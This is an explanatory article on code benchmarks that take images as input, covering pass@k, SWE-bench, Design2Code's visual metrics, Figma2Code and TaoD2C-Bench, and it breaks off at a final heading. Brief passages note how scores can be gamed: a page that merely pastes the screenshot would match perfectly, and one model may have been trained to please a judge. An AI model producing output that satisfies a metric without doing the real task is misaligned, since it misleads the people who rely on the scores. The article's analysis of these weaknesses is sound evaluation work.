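# Benchmarks for generating code from charts, interface designs and diagrams

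## What code benchmarks test, and what changes when the task is given as a picture

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure and compare how well language models write programs. In most of them, the specification of what the code must do is text. Since about 2024, a growing number of benchmarks have replaced the text with a picture or added a picture to it. The model may be given a screenshot of a webpage to rebuild, a chart to redraw, a flowchart to turn into a program, or a bug report with a screenshot of what went wrong. These tasks need a multimodal model, a language model that accepts images as well as text.

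Programmers routinely work from pictures like these. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a designer who hands a mockup to a front-end engineer and an architect who sketches a flowchart, and it covers 150 systems that turn such material into code. Measuring how well these systems work is difficult because the standard methods for grading code were developed for tasks given as text and only partly apply to tasks given as pictures.

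### HumanEval, pass@k and SWE-bench

HumanEval is the usual reference point for small coding problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub and might already have seen the answers to existing exercises, which is known as contamination. The model receives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should return, then writes the rest. Unit tests, which automatically check that a program returns the right output for a given input, determine whether the answer is correct. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, since Python counts positions from zero. Codex, the OpenAI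 model introduced in the paper, solved this problem in about 17% of its attempts.

At the time, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs can do the same job. They also scored Codex's answers with BLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. Running the code avoids this problem because a test checks only what the program returns.

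Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred, so a score means little without the number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs and look, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed

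pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all wrong. Take n = 6 samples, of which c = 2 are correct, and k = 3. There are 20 ways to pick three programs out of six, and 4 ways to pick three from the four wrong ones. The chance of three failures is 4/20, and pass@3 is 0.8. It is tempting to reason that a third of the programs are correct and to compute 1 − (2/3)³, which gives about 0.70. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

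To benefit from a high pass@100, a user also needs the tests to pick out the program that works. Pass@1 is the relevant score for a user who gets only one answer.

A wrong program can pass a small set of unit tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) tested a range of models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and almost every score dropped, pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Top scores on the original HumanEval were also nearing the maximum by then. *L2MAC* (2023) presents a multi-agent system using GPT-4 that reached 90.2% pass@1.

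*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moved the test from single functions to whole projects. It started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, that changed the project's tests and that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the codebase from before the repair, on average some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a set of edits to those files. The patch succeeds if the tests that the human repair fixed now pass and the tests for existing behaviour still do. The human repairs averaged only about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to edit. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, and 4.8% when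 it was given the files that needed editing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had confirmed to be solvable, and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant that requires larger changes across several files. Private company code remains harder. Claude Fable 5.1 led Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) in September with 38.8% on ten tasks from codebases that are not on the public internet.

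SWE-bench is mostly textual, but some of its issues include images. Jimenez and colleagues found images in 2% of issues overall, but in 32% of those from matplotlib, Python's main plotting library, where bugs are often visual. The images appear in the issue text only as links. The researchers suggested that solving these issues might require a multimodal model or a separate tool for processing images.

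### How a model takes in an image

A multimodal model couples a vision encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers, to a language model that can write code. Zhang and colleagues name GPT-4V, Gemini, Claude and Qwen-VL as examples. In the common design, the software scales the image to a permitted size and cuts it into a grid of small squares. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each square or small group of squares, and a further layer converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes image pieces and word pieces as one sequence and writes its answer a piece at a time. It has to work out the buttons in an interface or the numbers behind a chart from the image pieces, and any detail that the scaling blurred is lost. Every square also takes up some of the context, the limited amount of input that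 a model can handle at once, so large pictures use a lot of it, and Zhang and colleagues note that dense screenshots can overflow it. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial workaround, in which the model writes a short program that crops the picture and then examines the crop.

### Reproducing a picture and doing what it describes

Zhao and colleagues write the text-only task as C = LLM(T), where the model maps a description T to a program C. With a picture, the task becomes C = MLLM(I, T), where I is the image and T may be only a brief instruction. How this changes the scoring depends on how the program is supposed to relate to the picture, and the benchmarks fall into two groups on this point.

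In a reproduction task, the model receives a reference image, such as a screenshot or a chart, and writes a program to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues call this goal the reconstruction objective. The benchmark runs the program, captures the picture it produces (rendering), and compares that picture with the reference image. Very many programs can be correct. In *Reverse Engineering Mobile Application User Interfaces With REMAUI*, Nguyen and Csallner observed that vastly different arrangements of nested elements can look nearly or exactly the same on a phone screen. Comparing the answer with the original code therefore has the same problem that Chen and colleagues found with BLEU, and there is usually no function to test by calling it with an input and checking the output. Benchmarks therefore compare the two pictures. They can compute one number for overall similarity, pair up parts such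 as text blocks, bars and legends and compare each pair, or ask another multimodal model to grade the match.

All of these metrics measure how closely the output resembles the target, whereas a unit test either passes or fails. If a page scores 0.85, pass@k can't be calculated until someone decides what score counts as a pass. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program can look right when rendered and still contain wrong chart data or buttons that do nothing. In the extreme case, a page containing only the screenshot, pasted in as an image, would match perfectly but be useless as a webpage.

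In the other family of tasks, the code must do what the picture describes, which Zhang and colleagues call an execution objective. A flowchart specifies a procedure, and the program that follows it need not draw anything. A bug screenshot shows a fault that the repaired code must no longer have. HumanEval-V is a benchmark of short programming problems that cannot be solved from the text without the accompanying diagram. Unit tests and pass@k work here as they do for tasks given as text. Interactive webpages belong to both families, because they must look like the picture and also respond correctly to clicks and typing, and a still image can only show how they look.

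### What the picture adds

Part of the added work is reading the text in the picture. Button labels, axis numbers and error messages may be only a few pixels high, and misreading one digit on an axis can make every value taken from a chart wrong.

Layout takes more inference, because a screenshot shows the text and images on a page but not the containers that hold them. Zhang and colleagues report that models that write code directly from pixels tend to flatten this structure or make one up. Four product cards in a row might be the children of a flexible row, cells in a table, or boxes at fixed coordinates, which all look the same until someone narrows the window.

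If a chart does not print its numbers, a model has to estimate them from the picture, and programming skill will not recover them. For example, if an axis runs from 0 to 100 over a height of 400 pixels, a bar 250 pixels tall has a value of 62.5, and an error of four pixels changes the estimate by one unit. Leading models now read charts well. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.9% in June 2026 on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and 93.5% with tools. But answering a question about a chart is easier than reproducing the chart in code, which requires reading every series, label and colour.

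Prose is read from start to finish, but a flowchart shows the order of its steps with arrows, which may cross. A decision box has two exits, one for yes and one for no. If the model swaps them, the program may still run without an error but do the opposite of what the diagram shows.

A screenshot also leaves out behavior, such as what a button does or how the page adapts to a smaller screen. Written specifications have gaps too, and many bug reports are vague. But a HumanEval description can state a rule for all inputs in one sentence, while a model given a picture often has to guess the rule from a single case.

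Pictures can also help. Zhao and colleagues argue that an image conveys dense spatial information that is laborious to put into words, and that some of it is lost in the process. A poor score on a picture task does not by itself show whether the model misread the picture or could not write the program, so researchers try to tell these apart by giving a model the same task once as text and once as an image.

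### From REMAUI and pix2code to multimodal models

Attempts to generate code from screenshots predate multimodal models. In 2015 Nguyen and Csallner built REMAUI, which turned a picture of a phone app's screen into Android code. It used optical character recognition to find words and computer vision to find the edges of other elements, then used hand-written rules to group these into lists and containers. Many of the rules corrected errors in the character recognition, which in one example had mistaken the photographs in a contact list for words. On 488 screenshots from more than 100 apps, the generated interfaces resembled the originals both pixel by pixel and in how their elements were nested.

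*pix2code* (Beltramelli, 2017) replaced the rules with a neural network that learned the whole mapping from examples. The system resized each screenshot to 256 by 256 pixels without preserving its proportions, then predicted a description of the layout, one symbol at a time, in a small special-purpose language. An ordinary compiler turned that description into code for iOS, Android or the web. The system ignored the wording of labels. Its accuracy of over 77% is the share of symbols that matched the reference description on randomly generated screens, so it is not comparable with later scores on real webpages.

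Other researchers then trained networks to detect buttons, text fields and other elements before assembling the code, so any element the detector missed was absent from the result. General multimodal models such as GPT-4V need neither the detector nor the special language, because they write ordinary web code directly from a screenshot. Researchers first compared these models at this task on Design2Code, a benchmark of 484 real webpages.

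## Design2Code: rebuilding a webpage from a screenshot

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *Design2Code* from real published webpages because earlier work on this task had relied on simple or artificial designs. They followed the links in the validation set of C4, a large public collection of web text, and merged each page's CSS (its styling rules) into its HTML (its text and structure) so that one file held the whole page. This gave them 127,900 pages.

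An automatic filter removed files of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), pages made up only of text or only of images, and duplicates, leaving about 14,000 pages. Si and colleagues then removed whatever pointed outside the file, including scripts, embedded frames, audio and links. They replaced each image or video with a placeholder, since a model that sees only a screenshot cannot supply the originals. Two of the researchers then spent about a week checking 7,000 pages by hand. They kept 484, rejecting pages that still needed outside files, contained private or harmful content, or had been spoiled by the cleaning, for instance because elements now overlapped.

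Only about one in fourteen of the checked pages survived. Si and colleagues don't report how often each reason led to rejection, but a page that relies on scripts for its layout, or that consists mostly of pictures, is likely to look broken after this treatment. The benchmark probably leans towards plainer, text-heavy sites. In a sample of 120 pages, the most common kinds were company and organisation sites, blogs and personal homepages. The benchmark's pages are still real ones, with an average of 158 HTML tags and 31,216 tokens of code.

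The model receives the screenshot and an instruction to reproduce the page as a single HTML file with the CSS inside it. Blue rectangles mark where images were, and the model has to insert a placeholder file called rick.jpg there. It does not need to write JavaScript. Si and colleagues call this direct prompting and also tried two variants. Text-augmented prompting adds all the page's text to the instruction, so the model does not have to read it from the screenshot. In self-revision, the model receives the reference screenshot, its earlier code and the page that code produced, and tries to improve the match.

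Other datasets for this task differ in where their pages come from and how they score the results. WebSight consists of 823,000 pages written by a language model. It is only for training, so it has no scoring method, and its pages are much simpler than Design2Code's, with 19 tags on average. Web2Code combines a large training set with an evaluation in which a multimodal model grades the result. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong et al., 2025) describes the screenshots in both Web2Code and Design2Code as relatively simple. WebCode2M takes its pages from the real web. Its scores include a model judge's grade, measures of visual similarity, and TreeBLEU, which compares the nesting of HTML elements with that in the original code.

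### Why comparing the code fails

Before Design2Code, researchers usually scored generated webpages by comparing the text of the code, such as by counting the edits needed to turn one file into the other. These scores share BLEU's weakness, since very different code can produce the same page. Si and colleagues add that a small difference in the code can also change the page a lot. Changing a column's width from 100% to 10% deletes only one character but squeezes the text into a narrow strip. The models could not have reproduced the original files anyway. Si and colleagues capped the commercial models' answers at 4,096 tokens, less than a seventh of the length of the average original.

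*PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on WebCode2M, and its results show this problem with TreeBLEU. VinciCoder-8B, an open model, scored more than twice as high on TreeBLEU as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (34.5 against 15.9), although its pages looked less like the originals (78.3 against 90.0 on visual similarity). The paper attributes VinciCoder's higher TreeBLEU score to its training on WebCode2M's original code, which taught it to structure its pages in the same way.

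### From two screenshots to five scores

Design2Code therefore renders the generated file and compares its screenshot with the reference image. The first score, CLIP similarity, compares the screenshots as wholes. It uses CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. Before applying CLIP, Si and colleagues fill each text box in both screenshots using the pixels around it, which removes the text, and resize the screenshots to squares. The score measures how close the two resulting lists are.

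The other four scores depend on finding the blocks of text on each page. Character recognition proved too unreliable for this, so the scoring program uses the code of both pages instead. It gives every piece of text its own colour, takes two extra screenshots and locates each block by the pixels that changed.

The program then pairs the blocks of the two pages. It computes how similar the wording is in every possible pair and uses a standard assignment algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. It ignores pairs with a similarity below 0.5. One page may split text into two blocks that the other keeps in one, so the program also tries merging neighbouring blocks. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing can still go wrong when the two pages divide their text very differently.

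Block-match measures how much of the two pages' text found a partner. Let M be the set of matched pairs, U_R the unmatched blocks of the reference page, U_G the unmatched blocks of the generated page, and S the area of a block. Then

block-match = Σ_M [S(r) + S(g)] / ( Σ_M [S(r) + S(g)] + Σ_{U_R} S(r) + Σ_{U_G} S(g) ),

where r and g are blocks of the reference and the generated page. Suppose the reference page has a heading of 6,000 square pixels, a paragraph of 20,000 and a footer of 4,000. The model reproduces the heading at 5,000 and the paragraph at 19,000, leaves out the footer, and invents a "Subscribe" button of 2,000. The matched area is 6,000 + 5,000 + 20,000 + 19,000 = 50,000. The missing footer and the invented button add 6,000 to the denominator, so block-match is 50,000/56,000, or about 0.89. If the model had instead reproduced the footer at its original size and left out the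 paragraph, the score would have been 19,000/41,000, or about 0.46.

The remaining three scores are averages over the matched pairs:

- **Text** is twice the number of characters that the two blocks share, divided by the total number of characters in both. "Contact" in place of "Contact us" scores 14/17, or 0.82.
- **Position** is 1 − max(|x_g − x_r|, |y_g − y_r|), where x and y are the coordinates of the blocks' centres as fractions of the page's width and height. A heading that should be centred at x = 0.5 but sits at x = 0.2 scores 0.7.
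- **Colour** compares the colours of the two texts with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to the human eye.

A page that reproduces only the heading, but does so perfectly, gets full marks on all three averages. Only its block-match score, and perhaps its CLIP score, will be lower because the rest is missing. Type size hardly affects the scores either. If every block has a match, a heading at half the right size loses nothing on block-match, and the position score is based only on the heading's centre. Images are not text blocks, so only the CLIP score responds directly to a missing picture.

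CLIP similarity can also be high for poor reproductions. When Idefics2-8B, a small open model, revised its own output, its block-match score fell to 12.3 out of 100, but its CLIP similarity was still 78.4. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, reached 90.4, so a CLIP score of 85 is much weaker evidence of a good reproduction than it seems.

### How far the scores agree with people

Si and colleagues also had paid annotators compare generated pages for 100 of the reference pages. Each comparison showed the reference and two generated pages, one of them always from Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision with direct prompting. Five annotators judged which page was closer to the reference, and the majority decided. They were instructed to check content first, then layout, then style. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

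To see whether the automatic scores could predict these choices, the researchers fitted a logistic regression on half of the pages and tested it on the other half. The regression used the differences between two pages on the five scores to predict which page the annotators preferred, and it was right 79.9% of the time. Position and block-match had the most weight, followed by CLIP and colour. Text similarity had a negative weight, so other things being equal, a page with more accurate wording was slightly less likely to be preferred. Si and colleagues conclude that people judge the overall look and don't read closely, and they argue against treating human preference as the final authority. That seems right for this task, since a wrong phone number matters on a company's website even if no annotator noticed it.

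The scores are more reliable for ranking whole systems than for comparing two individual pages. Across ten combinations of model and prompting method, the regression's predicted win rates had a correlation of 0.975 with the share of comparisons that annotators scored as wins or ties. For a single pair of pages, the prediction was wrong one time in five.

In a second test, annotators compared the reference pages with pages that GPT-4V had made by self-revision. They considered 49% of the generated pages good enough to replace the original, and in 64% of cases they preferred the generated page's design. These figures are weak evidence of how good the models already were, though they are often read that way. The annotators agreed much less on these questions (kappas of 0.32 and 0.26), and they had been told that minor details did not matter much. The original pages had also lost their photographs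 in the cleaning, which probably made their design less appealing.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows results for direct prompting in 2024 and some of the results that Sun, Gong and colleagues reported in October 2026. PrismaCoder-9B is their own open model. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Tested by | Block-match | Text | Position | Colour | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
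| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Si and colleagues, 2024 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4V | Si and colleagues, 2024 | 85.8 | 97.4 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 86.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Si and colleagues, 2024 | 90.2 | 97.5 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | Si and colleagues, 2024 | 93.0 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 83.7 | 82.3 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026 | 90.6 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
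| PrismaCoder-9B | Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

In 2024 the open models were far behind. LLaVA 1.6-7B's block-match score rose from 50.4 to 68.4 when it was given the page's text, so a large part of its difficulty was reading the text in the screenshot. Providing the text made no difference for GPT-4o. Self-revision brought small gains for GPT-4V and almost none for Claude 3 Opus.

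Since then, position and colour scores have improved most clearly, while block-match and text scores have hardly changed. The average of the five scores differs little between old and new models. GPT-4o averaged 90.2 in the original study and 88.2 when Sun, Gong and colleagues tested it. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from February 2026, averaged 90.2, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 92.2. The two GPT-4o averages differ by about as much as those of current models.

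Perhaps for this reason, companies now seem to use a different method to calculate the scores they advertise. In April 2026, *GLM-5V-Turbo* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave the company's model 94.8 on Design2Code, compared with 91.3 for Kimi K2.5 and 77.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The report's evaluation section does not include the method used to compute these numbers. They are probably not averages of the Design2Code paper's five scores, because Claude Opus 4.6 averages 90.2 on those.

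The scores more likely come from a model judge. Yang, Hong and colleagues work at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, and several of them also worked on GLM-5V-Turbo. They mainly report judge grades because, they say, these match human preferences better. Their Design2Code results include 35.3 for GPT-4o and 89.7 for GPT-5, and a score of 77.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 would fit that scale. GLM-5V-Turbo was also trained with their method, which rewards whichever of several rendered pages a judge prefers, so it may have been trained to produce pages that this kind of judge favors.

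Scores also vary with the judge. Sun, Gong and colleagues used one that gave GPT-4o 58.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 66.8. So GPT-4o has scored about 90, 58 and 35 on the same 484 pages, depending on the judge and the scoring method. A Design2Code score means little unless the scoring method is reported with it.

The newest scores also come from a judge. In November 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues reported 95.1 for their own model in *Bowerbird*, a paper from Ant Group. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 93.6, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.5-122B each scored 92.6, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 84.1.

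The tie between Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.5-122B suggests that models with similar Design2Code scores can differ widely on other webpage tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues also ran both models on Vision2Web, where an agent builds whole websites from design images. Kimi-K3 scored 79.0 there and Qwen3.5-122B scored 44.9. Interaction accounts for only part of this gap, since the scores were still 81.4 and 63.5 on Vision2Web's static pages, which the agent must match at desktop, tablet and phone widths. In Z.ai's own table, Claude Opus 4.6 is last on Design2Code but first on Vision2Web, where it scored 43.5 and GLM-5V-Turbo scored 31.0.

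### What remains hard, and what the score leaves out

Long pages are harder. In the 2024 results for GPT-4V, the number of tags in the original code was the best predictor of a low score, though its correlation with block-match was only −0.28. Si and colleagues also built Design2Code-HARD, a set of 80 pages from GitHub. About a quarter of them have more than 500 tags, and about a fifth are not in English. With direct prompting, GPT-4o's block-match fell from 93.0 on the main set to 56.6 on the harder set. It rose to 67.7 when the prompt included the page's text, and to 72.1 when the model also revised its own output.

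An obvious way to handle long pages is to divide them into parts. *UIBenchKit* (Le, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 16 models and five methods under the same conditions on Design2Code and on 348 pages from another benchmark. One method was direct prompting, and the other four divide the screenshot into regions or blocks, write code for each and assemble the pieces. The shared conditions were needed because each method's inventors had used their own prompts, models and settings, so nobody could tell whether a reported gain came from the method.

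LaTCoder, which divides the page into parts, improved the layout of complex pages and did well on block-match and position. Direct prompting did about as well on simpler pages. Le and colleagues also found that CLIP similarity can miss layout errors that the block scores detect.

Errors in dividing the screenshot into pieces were the main cause of incomplete or invalid pages. One method assumes that everything lines up horizontally and vertically, so it has trouble with slanted elements. LaTCoder looks for strong visual boundaries and sometimes cuts through decorative lines or even text. Later steps then build on these errors, as they did in older systems that started by detecting buttons and text fields. This is a weakness of the pipelines more than of the models, which can take the whole screenshot as input.

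Small, conspicuous faults are another difficulty for both the models and the scoring. Sun, Gong and colleagues describe a generated page whose footer lies across the middle, on top of the list of services, and cuts off a button. A judge asked for one overall grade noticed the fault but still gave the page 78 out of 100. When a judge instead worked through a weighted list of visual checks written for that page, the score was 0.18 out of 1. Si and colleagues' scores would probably be lenient too, even though a visitor would see at once that something was broken. The footer's wording and colour are right, and if the page has ten text blocks and the footer is off by 0.3 of the page's height, the position score drops by only 0.03.

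The score leaves out much of what makes a webpage work. The cleaning removed scripts and links, so buttons only have to look right. Later benchmarks added tests that click on the page. The reference image shows only one window width, so a page built from boxes at fixed coordinates loses no points. The scoring also doesn't reward maintainable code.

Contamination is also hard to rule out, because the pages come from a public collection and the benchmark has been public since 2024. Sun, Gong and colleagues removed training examples whose instructions shared long runs of words with test instructions. That check does little for Design2Code, because the instruction is the same for all 484 pages and only the screenshot differs. A training example could pair a test page with a differently worded instruction and pass the filter.

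## Figma2Code and TaoD2C-Bench: professional designs and code that can be maintained

Design2Code gives the model only a screenshot. A professional developer usually also receives the designer's file, often made in the design program Figma. A Figma file is a tree of layers, each with a type, a name, an exact position and size, and properties such as colour, font and corner radius. The file also contains the text, icons, photographs and the designer's reusable components, such as a standard button. A model that sees only a screenshot has to estimate the height of a heading, but with the file it can look up the exact value.

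Some files also contain layout constraints. Figma's Auto Layout lets a designer arrange elements in a row or column with a set gap, so the others move when one grows. Without it, the file gives little more than coordinates, and the developer has to guess what should happen on a wider screen. The file doesn't contain HTML, so the developer still has to decide whether a box becomes a navigation bar or a list.

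### How Figma2Code turns files into test items

For *FIGMA2CODE*, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,100 free files from Figma's community site and split them into about 30,000 pages. They used simple rules to remove near-empty pages and pages with extreme proportions, and compared CLIP embeddings to remove near-duplicates. Design experts then discarded unfinished designs, cover sheets and slides. That left 3,055 pages, and the researchers chose 213 of these for the benchmark, keeping the mix of phone and desktop designs, complexity and content. About a third of the designs do not use Auto Layout.

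Raw Figma data is bulky because it includes hidden layers, editor settings and icons made of many separate shapes. Gui and colleagues deleted layers that do not affect the picture, merged the pieces of each icon into one image file and replaced Figma's internal image codes with ordinary file paths. Most of the design descriptions are under 250,000 tokens, but a few reach 2.5 million.

The model receives the description and the screenshot, with instructions to match the design and keep the code responsive and maintainable. It writes an HTML page that uses Tailwind, a library of ready-made style classes.

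### Scoring the looks and the code separately

The designs come without reference code, so the scores use only the design image and the generated page. Two scores measure appearance. Visual embedding similarity works like Design2Code's CLIP score but uses DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, which is more sensitive to fine differences in layout. Mean absolute error is the average difference between corresponding pixels, and ranges from 0 for identical images to 1.

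Pixel error can be misleading. If black text covers 4% of the pixels on a white page, a blank reproduction has an error of only 0.04. A reproduction with perfect text but a background one fifth darker has an error of about 0.19, because nearly every pixel is off. Gui and colleagues chose this score because an earlier study had found that it agreed well with human preferences, but their own comparison with human ratings found both poor reproductions with low error and good ones with high error.

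Responsiveness means that a page adapts to different screen sizes. One measure is the share of layout settings in relative units, such as a width of 50% instead of 500 pixels. The other is the share of positioned elements that use absolute or fixed positioning, which places an element at set coordinates, outside the page's normal flow, so the content after it doesn't move down when the element grows.

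Code is maintainable if another developer can understand and change it. Gui and colleagues measure the share of HTML elements with a meaningful tag, such as "header" or "article", rather than the all-purpose "div". They also count arbitrary values, such as left-[20px] in Tailwind. This class places an element 20 pixels from the left, just as left-5 does, but it bypasses the shared scale that keeps spacing consistent across a site.

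The table shows six of the ten models, all from 2024 and 2025. Higher is better for similarity, relative units and meaningful tags, and lower is better for the rest. The last four columns are percentages.

| Model | Visual similarity | Pixel error | Relative units | Absolute positioning | Meaningful tags | Arbitrary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.841 | 0.187 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 37.7 |
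| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.811 | 0.194 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 25.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.800 | 0.182 | 2.3 | 31.1 | 13.9 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.776 | 0.191 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.741 | 0.223 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 25.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.618 | 0.238 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 35.8 | 0.9 |

The four models with the most faithful pages used arbitrary values for 23% to 50% of their classes, while the other six stayed below 8%. Zhang and colleagues cite GPT-5's figure as evidence that the most faithful model wrote the least maintainable code. This is slightly overstated, because Grok 4's code was worse than GPT-5's on this measure and its pages were less similar to the designs.

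The strong models were probably copying numbers out of the file. When Gui and colleagues removed the style or position data from the input of ERNIE 4.5, a model from Baidu, its code became slightly more maintainable. The prompt may also have encouraged copying, because it describes the file as the authoritative source for spacing and sizes, so a model that copies every coordinate is partly following instructions. The extreme case is a Figma plugin that converts files by fixed rules, without a language model. It had the lowest pixel error in the study, 0.12, but 58% absolute positioning and no relative units.

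The good code scores also call for caution, because they may reflect the prompt more than the code. When ERNIE 4.5 saw only the screenshot, its code had almost no absolute positioning and no arbitrary values, and Gui and colleagues conclude that image-only methods give the most responsive and maintainable code. Their additional measures suggest otherwise, since under 1% of the containers on those pages used flexbox or grid, the CSS layouts that let contents rearrange, and none of the pages had rules for different window widths. The image-only prompts came from Design2Code, which asks for ordinary CSS, and a page without Tailwind classes cannot contain arbitrary Tailwind values.

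The same experiment suggests that once a model has the file's data, adding a screenshot hardly improves visual similarity but helps the model choose meaningful tags. ERNIE 4.5's visual similarity was 0.565 with the screenshot alone, 0.680 with the data alone and 0.692 with both. Adding the screenshot to the data raised the share of meaningful tags from 21% to 32%. Perhaps a navigation bar is easier to recognise in a picture than in a list of rectangles.

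### TaoD2C-Bench: requirements for each design

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TaoD2C-Bench* that absolute positioning is the right choice for elements that overlap others, so a low rate of it is not always good. One of their designs requires it for a filter, but it would be wrong for a set of cards in another. They therefore replaced general rules of good style with a list of requirements for each design.

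The benchmark, published in October 2026, comes from Zhejiang University and Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. It uses 2,861 production designs from 17 commercial platforms. Two senior front-end engineers annotated them and a third expert reviewed the results, which took 18 months. The annotations cover four matters:

- which component from the company's library to use, and with which properties, such as a switch that is on;
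- which elements belong together in one container;
- how a container aligns its contents, for instance by spreading them from edge to edge;
- which elements need special positioning.

Each annotation is either required or optional. Optional annotations record choices left to the developer, so a model isn't penalized for ignoring them. About a third of the position annotations in the test set are optional, which shows that more than one solution is often acceptable.

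The test set has 421 designs, 152 for business users and 269 for shoppers. Eight models attempted three tasks on each design. In end-to-end generation, the model gets the image, the layer data and the component library's documentation, and writes a page in React, a framework for building pages from reusable components. In requirement inference, it gets the same input but only lists the requirements. In requirement realisation, it also gets the experts' requirements and writes the page.

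The scoring program runs the page and matches its containers and components to the annotated ones by type and degree of overlap. It then computes an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a design requires ten groupings and the generated page contains twelve, of which six match, precision is 6/12, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55 on a scale of 100.

The table gives the mean of the eight models for each task, with the best model in brackets.

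| Requirement | End-to-end generation | Inference | Realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component type | 57.4 (Kimi K3, 63.3) | 58.0 (Kimi K3, 59.7) | 75.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85.8) |
| Component properties | 37.2 (GPT-5.6 Terra, 44.3) | not scored | 61.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.1) |
| Grouping | 53.0 (Qwen3.8-Max, 59.5) | 56.9 (Qwen3.8-Max, 71.4) | 59.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.3) |
| Alignment | 23.3 (GPT-5.6 Terra, 30.5) | 29.9 (GPT-5.6 Terra, 37.1) | 41.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.8) |
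| Position | 32.2 (Qwen3.8-Max, 45.4) | 46.0 (Kimi K3, 51.9) | 53.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1) |

### Where the errors arise

The most useful comparison is between end-to-end generation and realisation, because they are scored identically and differ only in whether the model is given the list of requirements. With the list, the mean score rose by 24 points for component properties, 22 for position and 18 each for component type and alignment. Much of the failure in the end-to-end task therefore comes from models not working out what the design requires. But the mean score for alignment was only 41 even with the list, which suggests that models also have trouble writing the code.

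Models differ in how well they infer requirements and how well they implement them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was seventh of eight at inferring alignment, with 20.6, but it was the best at implementing every kind of requirement once it had the list. Its position score went from 33.8 to 77.1. GPT-5.6 Terra was the best at inferring alignment but reached only 47.2 at implementing it. The two models' end-to-end alignment scores, 24.6 and 30.5, are fairly similar and don't show that the models need different improvements.

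Grouping rose by only 7 points, which may be partly due to the scoring. Every container with at least two visible children counts as an attempted grouping, so an extra wrapper around two buttons lowers precision, even though a developer would hardly mind it. The inference scores are also not directly comparable with the others, because a listed requirement must match the experts' set of layers exactly, while a container in the code only has to overlap sufficiently with the annotated one. Shi and colleagues ran five of the eight models at medium or low reasoning effort, so those models could probably do better.

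The code scores rose, but the pages looked much the same as before. The mean of the main visual score, which combines overall similarity, completeness and layout, went from 80.2 to 80.4, and three models scored slightly lower. This is stronger evidence than Figma2Code's comparison between models, because the same models built the same designs twice. In one example, a model had used fixed gaps where the design required the contents to spread from edge to edge, and the two versions look identical until the container changes width.

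### Frameworks and existing code

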